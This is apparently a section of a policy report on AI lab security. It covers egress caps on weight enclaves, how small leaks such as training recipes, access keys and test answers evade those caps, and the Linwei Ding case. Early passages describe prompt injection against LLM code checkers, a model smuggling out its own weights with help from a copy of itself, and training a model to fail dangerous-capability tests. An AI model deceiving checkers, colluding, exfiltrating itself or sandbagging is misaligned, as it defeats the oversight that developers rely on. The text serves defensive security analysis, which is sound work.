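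Besides sorting tables, a language model could read thousands of lines of research code overnight, compare them with the project's stated purpose, and point a human checker to the lines that open the weight file. This would save the most time on code review, which accounts for two-thirds of the hours in the 40-researcher estimate.

However, a language model can be fooled by the material it checks. An intruder might add a comment to the code stating that the security team has already approved it, or bury instructions to the checker in a long results file. The intruder could also get a copy of the checker, or a similar model, and test different versions of a file on it until one passes.

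Mistakes of this kind tend to repeat. If a checker catches one tampered file in 100, and each file is an independent chance to catch the thief, the probability that 1,000 tampered files all get through is about 1 in 23,000. But if the thief has found a format that the checker always accepts, all 1,000 will pass. A second copy of the same checker wouldn't help, but a different model or a person might detect the pattern.

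The developer also has to decide which model checks the outputs. If a model were trying to smuggle out its own weights, a copy of the same model might help it. A weaker model from another developer would be safer, and it should run on a separate machine that the enclave's users and agents can't change.

People may also stop looking carefully once the software is usually right. If 99 of every 100 files the software marks green are harmless, a tired checker will soon approve green files without opening them. A developer can test for this by occasionally inserting a file with dummy data hidden in it and recording whether anyone objects.

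## Recipes, insights and other leaks too small for a cap to stop

If a checker misses 1 MB of stolen weights, less than a hundred-thousandth of the weights has leaked, but some methods for training a better model fit in one sentence. The Chinchilla rule, for example, amounts to "increase the parameters and the training tokens in equal proportion", which is about 70 bytes. To delay that sentence by two years, a cap would have to limit the connection to one bit every 31 hours, making it useless for research. Even then, anyone who had read the sentence could leave with it in memory.

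A *training recipe* is the set of choices made in building a model, such as its architecture, its mixture of data, the order of its training stages and dozens of numerical settings. The table gives rough sizes for parts of a recipe and some other small secrets, with the time each would take to send over the 16-kilobit line.

| Secret | Size | Time to leave |
|---|---:|---:|
| A 256-bit access key | 32 bytes | 0.02 seconds |
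| The Chinchilla rule | 70 bytes | 0.04 seconds |
| The values of 50 training settings | 200 bytes | 0.1 seconds |
| Answers to 10,000 questions with four options each | 2.5 KB | 1 second |
| A research paper that describes a method in full | 80 KB | 40 seconds |
| 2,000 pages of internal documents | 6 MB | 50 minutes |

Everything except the internal documents is smaller than a 100 KB image of a single chart. Thiergart and colleagues count AI research and software, as well as the weights, among the assets their draft standard has to protect, but their bandwidth limit helps only with the weights.

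### What a training method is worth

One way to value a method is by the computing power it saves. *Algorithmic progress* is the yearly fall in the computation needed to train a model of a given ability, and estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that found a two- to sixfold fall each year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the fall in cost at about fourfold at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. An analysis in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts it at about sixtyfold, or a halving every two months.

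Suppose a stolen recipe moves a rival's knowledge forward by six months. If the computation needed falls by a factor of g each year, the recipe reduces the rival's training bill by the square root of g. For a model that would otherwise cost $200 million to train, the estimates give these results:

| Yearly fall in computation | Saving from a six-month lead | Remaining cost |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2-fold | 1.4-fold | $141 million |
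| 4-fold | 2-fold | $100 million |
| 10-fold | 3.2-fold | $63 million |
| 60-fold | 7.7-fold | $26 million |

The saving is large in every row, but the rival still has to pay for a training run, which someone who steals the weights avoids. But a good recipe can improve every model the rival trains afterwards, while a stolen model goes out of date.

The table probably overstates what a written recipe can save, because better training data may account for much of the measured progress. Epoch AI finds it plausible that better data accounts for most of it. A list of data sources and filters is short, but a trillion tokens of the data itself take up about 4 TB as plain text, or more than 500 GB even if a language model compressed them to a seventh of that size. An egress cap therefore protects the training data at least as well as it protects the weights.

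### Two short methods with large savings

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates the savings from individual methods. One is the Chinchilla rule, which replaced earlier advice to increase the number of parameters faster than the amount of data. By the paper's calculation, a developer who followed the old advice would have needed 3.7 times as much computation for the same result at the scale typical of notable models in 2023, which was well below that of the largest runs. The gap widens at larger scales. Even if it were only 3.7-fold for a $200 million run, and cost rose in proportion to computation, the same result would have cost $740 million under the old advice, so the 70-byte sentence would have saved $540 million on a single model.

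That figure comes from formulas for how models improve with scale, and it assumes that developers followed the old advice. Gundlach and colleagues tested a bigger change experimentally, the switch from an older network design called the LSTM to the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use. They trained small models of both kinds, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to predict text moderately well, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding level.

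Most methods save much less. When Gundlach and colleagues changed one component at a time, such as the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights), most changes saved less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains between the LSTM and a modern Transformer gives a 21.7-fold saving, but the changes together saved only a factor of 7.9. So a thief who takes one method at random will usually gain little.

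Amodei was thinking of the exceptions when he told the Council on Foreign Relations that many of these secrets are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He had an interest in valuing them highly, because he runs a company that owns such secrets and was asking for government help to protect them. But the Chinchilla calculation also shows that one sentence can be worth at least $100 million. Short descriptions can also be enough to pass on a method. In the experiments by Bertran and colleagues described earlier, summaries of at most 32 tokens usually let a fresh AI agent match or nearly match the original result.

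### Why a recipe is not yet a model

A company with a stolen recipe still needs processors, data and engineers who can run thousands of machines together for months. Much of what those engineers know, such as which warning signs to ignore and how to rescue an unstable training run, is not written down. This obstacle could shrink if AI agents take over much of the work, the situation Thiergart and colleagues have in mind for their standard.

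Chips are harder to replace. Amodei argued that whoever has more of them can train a better model, however much methods improve. Some methods also save more computation at larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a hypothetical change that saves a factor of 2 in a run of 10¹⁵ operations and a factor of 1,000 in a run of 10²⁵. A small group that stole such a method would gain very little, while a rival with large data centres could use it fully.

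A thief also avoids the cost of large-scale testing. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by a University of Chicago team, which found that the largest past advances needed a lot of computation to develop and validate. The original developer has to test many ideas, including ones that fail, but a rival who learns which idea worked can go straight to it. A list of 1,000 planned experiments, with one bit for each result, would also show the rival which ideas to skip, and the results would take up only 125 bytes.

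The value of a secret also falls as others discover or publish it. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and the Chinchilla rule is public too, so two of the most valuable known methods spread without theft. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, within months and with less training computation. If rivals are usually only a few months behind, most stolen recipes will be worth at most a few months' lead.

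Even a temporary lead can matter when an ability is dangerous. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that better methods could eventually let people train catastrophically dangerous models on small computer clusters that no government monitors. A leaked recipe could let everyone who receives it do this sooner, including people the developer would never have given it to.

### The theft from Google

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, shows how little data such a theft involves. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from Google's network to a personal cloud account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

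At 3,000 characters per page, 2,000 pages of plain text take up 6 MB, and diagrams would add to this. Over 11 months, that is about 18 KB a day, less than the size of one 5,000-word report. The two-year example allows almost 10,000 times as much.

The documents described the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large AI models, and some contained chip blueprints, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own company, Zhisuan. Prosecutors said he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

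In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood. The judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

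On 1 September, a court sentenced Ding to one day short of a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the investment firm MiraclePlus and three related entities. The sanctions bar Americans from buying significant amounts of their shares or bonds.

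The case is good evidence that a disorganised thief can take thousands of pages over most of a year. It is weaker evidence of what the pages were worth, since the trial evidence about Ding's company mainly concerned its plans. It also shows how slowly the law works. Police arrested Ding in March 2024, nearly two years after the first uploads, and the sanctions came more than four years after those uploads. By then, rivals could have discovered many of the same methods themselves.

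### Keys, test answers and model outputs

An access key is smaller than a recipe and can be more valuable if the thief already holds an encrypted copy of the weights. Changing the key afterwards doesn't help, because the old key still decrypts the stolen copy. The best protection is to keep the key where software cannot read it. Thiergart and colleagues require the AI processors in a weight enclave to store keys in a dedicated secure component that the host computer cannot access. An intruder who controls the host could still misuse the processor but could not copy the key.

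Leaked test answers damage evaluations instead of exposing the model. A developer that knows the questions on a private exam and obtains the 2.5 KB of answers can train its next model on both, and that model will score well whether or not it has the ability being tested. If the exam is meant to detect dangerous abilities, the developer could instead teach the model to fail. Evaluators therefore need protection from leaks too.

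Even a short answer from a model can be dangerous. Amodei said Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are meant for models that could let an unskilled person carry out steps towards a biological, chemical or radiological weapon that would otherwise take something like a doctorate in virology. Amodei thought that without safeguards, the number of people able to do such harm could rise from tens of thousands to tens of millions. The instructions for one such step might fill a few pages, and an egress cap would treat them like any other text of the same length.

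Thiergart and colleagues mention the risk that larger sets of answers could help a rival train an imitation of the model outside the enclave. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early imitation model that kept 97 per cent of the original's ability and took only 3 per cent as much computation to train. A set of 100,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each takes up 800 MB as plain text. Compressed to 1.4 bits per token, it would take up 35 MB, about a fifth of one day's allowance. A thief who could not get the weights could probably still use such a set to copy some of the model's skills, though not the whole model.

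### Using the model without taking it

An intruder may need to take only the result of the model's work. Suppose the intruder has the model use 10 million tokens to look for a flaw in a bank's software and write a program that exploits it. The reasoning would be 40 MB of text, but it can stay inside. The finished program might be 5 KB and would take under three seconds to send out.

In his 2024 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt ranked such unmonitored use below the loss of the weights but warned that it could cause "huge problems". That was before any model could break into a hardened company network without help, so a few hours of stolen use could now do much more damage.

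Greenblatt guessed that developers could make it hard for an intruder to continue such use without eventually being noticed. That would limit a long campaign, but an intruder who wants one exploit may finish before being noticed. If 100 copies of the model each write 50 tokens per second, the 10 million tokens take 33 minutes. In an enclave that runs thousands of copies, this would be a small part of the normal daily output.

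Thiergart and colleagues allow only approved, cryptographically signed code to run on an enclave's processors, and they ban interactive coding environments. These rules make it harder for an intruder to start a new program or retrain the model to remove its refusals, but they don't stop an intruder from sending harmful prompts to the approved program that runs the model. To guard against that, the enclave has to tie every prompt to an approved project, keep the full answers for inspection, and compare the number of tokens the processors generated with the number in the log. A gap of 10 million tokens would be a reason to investigate, even if only 5 KB of data had left the enclave.

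### What the weights reveal about training

Someone who studies the weights directly can see the number and width of the layers, the number of experts and usually the list of tokens. Interpretability researchers need most of this information, so a developer cannot hide it from them. The weights do not contain details of the training process such as the learning rates, the filters applied to the data or the experiments that failed.

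Model design seems to account for only a modest part of recent progress. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which appeared almost six years later. If training efficiency improved tenfold per year, DeepSeek-V3 should have been about a million times as efficient to train as GPT-2, yet the two designs are not very different. If most of the improvement came from better data and larger scale, a researcher who can read only the design will miss much of what made the model good.

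A patient researcher could recover some of the rest. Models tend to assign higher probability to passages they were trained on, so the researcher could test whether a particular book or website was in the training data. The list of tokens hints at the languages and programming code the developer expected. Comparing several versions of the model saved during training would reveal more, including how fast the weights changed and when new skills appeared. A developer can limit this by giving researchers only the final version unless their project is about training itself.

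The model's outputs may also reveal the recipe. If the developer trained the model on internal code or documents, a researcher might be able to get it to repeat them. The developer can check for this before granting access by prompting the model for known internal details. It is uncertain how much of a full recipe someone could piece together from all these clues. In a fair test, one team would try to reconstruct an open model's recipe from its weights, and the model's developer would then mark the result.

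### Keeping recipes away from the enclave

The simplest protection is to keep a recipe out of anywhere it isn't needed. An evaluator testing a finished model needs the weights and the software that runs them, but not the training code, the data mixture or the notes on failed experiments. The draft standard already limits each enclave to the minimum necessary software and allows several enclaves with no direct connection between them. A developer can therefore train a model in one enclave and let outsiders study it in another, so that an intruder or dishonest visitor who takes over the research enclave won't find the recipe there.

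A company can also divide knowledge among separate teams. One team might know how the company filters its data and another how it trains the model to reason, with few people knowing both. This limits what any one person can remember and take to a rival. It also slows research, because the people who could spot a connection between the two subjects may never see both. Companies will probably accept slower research only to protect their most valuable methods.

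Some physical protections matter much more for recipes than for weights. At two digits per second, a person would need nearly 4,800 years to read out the 125 GB payload, so an eavesdropper at the wall couldn't steal it, but could overhear the Chinchilla rule, which takes five seconds to say. Thiergart and colleagues therefore leave open the choice of some building rules, which depends on whether a company wants to protect its methods as well as its weights and keys.

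The draft suggests sending short experiment plans out of the enclave, which saves bandwidth but makes the outer boundary more important. A plan may contain the kind of idea a rival wants, and it is small enough to pass easily through the bandwidth limit, so its secrecy depends on the security of the larger company network.

Content review can catch a recipe that someone exports openly, provided the reviewer recognises it. To recognise it, reviewers have to know the company's secrets, which adds to the number of people who could leak them. A hidden recipe is harder to find. If a thief can hide data in a tenth of an uncompressed 30 KB report, those 3 KB could hold about 8,000 words of well-compressed text, which could be longer than the report itself. Fixed forms and rounded numbers leave much less room for hidden data, so they suit projects whose results don't need free text.

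Contracts deter people who have something to lose. The draft standard requires everyone with access to sign at least a nondisclosure agreement. People in more sensitive roles must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and those with the closest access to the weights must accept restrictions on later employment. Rules like these would have covered Ding's dealings with the Chinese start-up, but they would have helped only if Ding had reported the dealings or Google had found out about them.

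Delaying publication can help protect secrets that lose value over time. If rivals are likely to find a method within six months, a developer can ask outside researchers to withhold training details for that long and publish their other findings immediately. The delay should not cover safety problems that users or regulators need to know about. Delay doesn't reduce the harm from releasing access keys or weapon instructions, which remain just as dangerous after six months.
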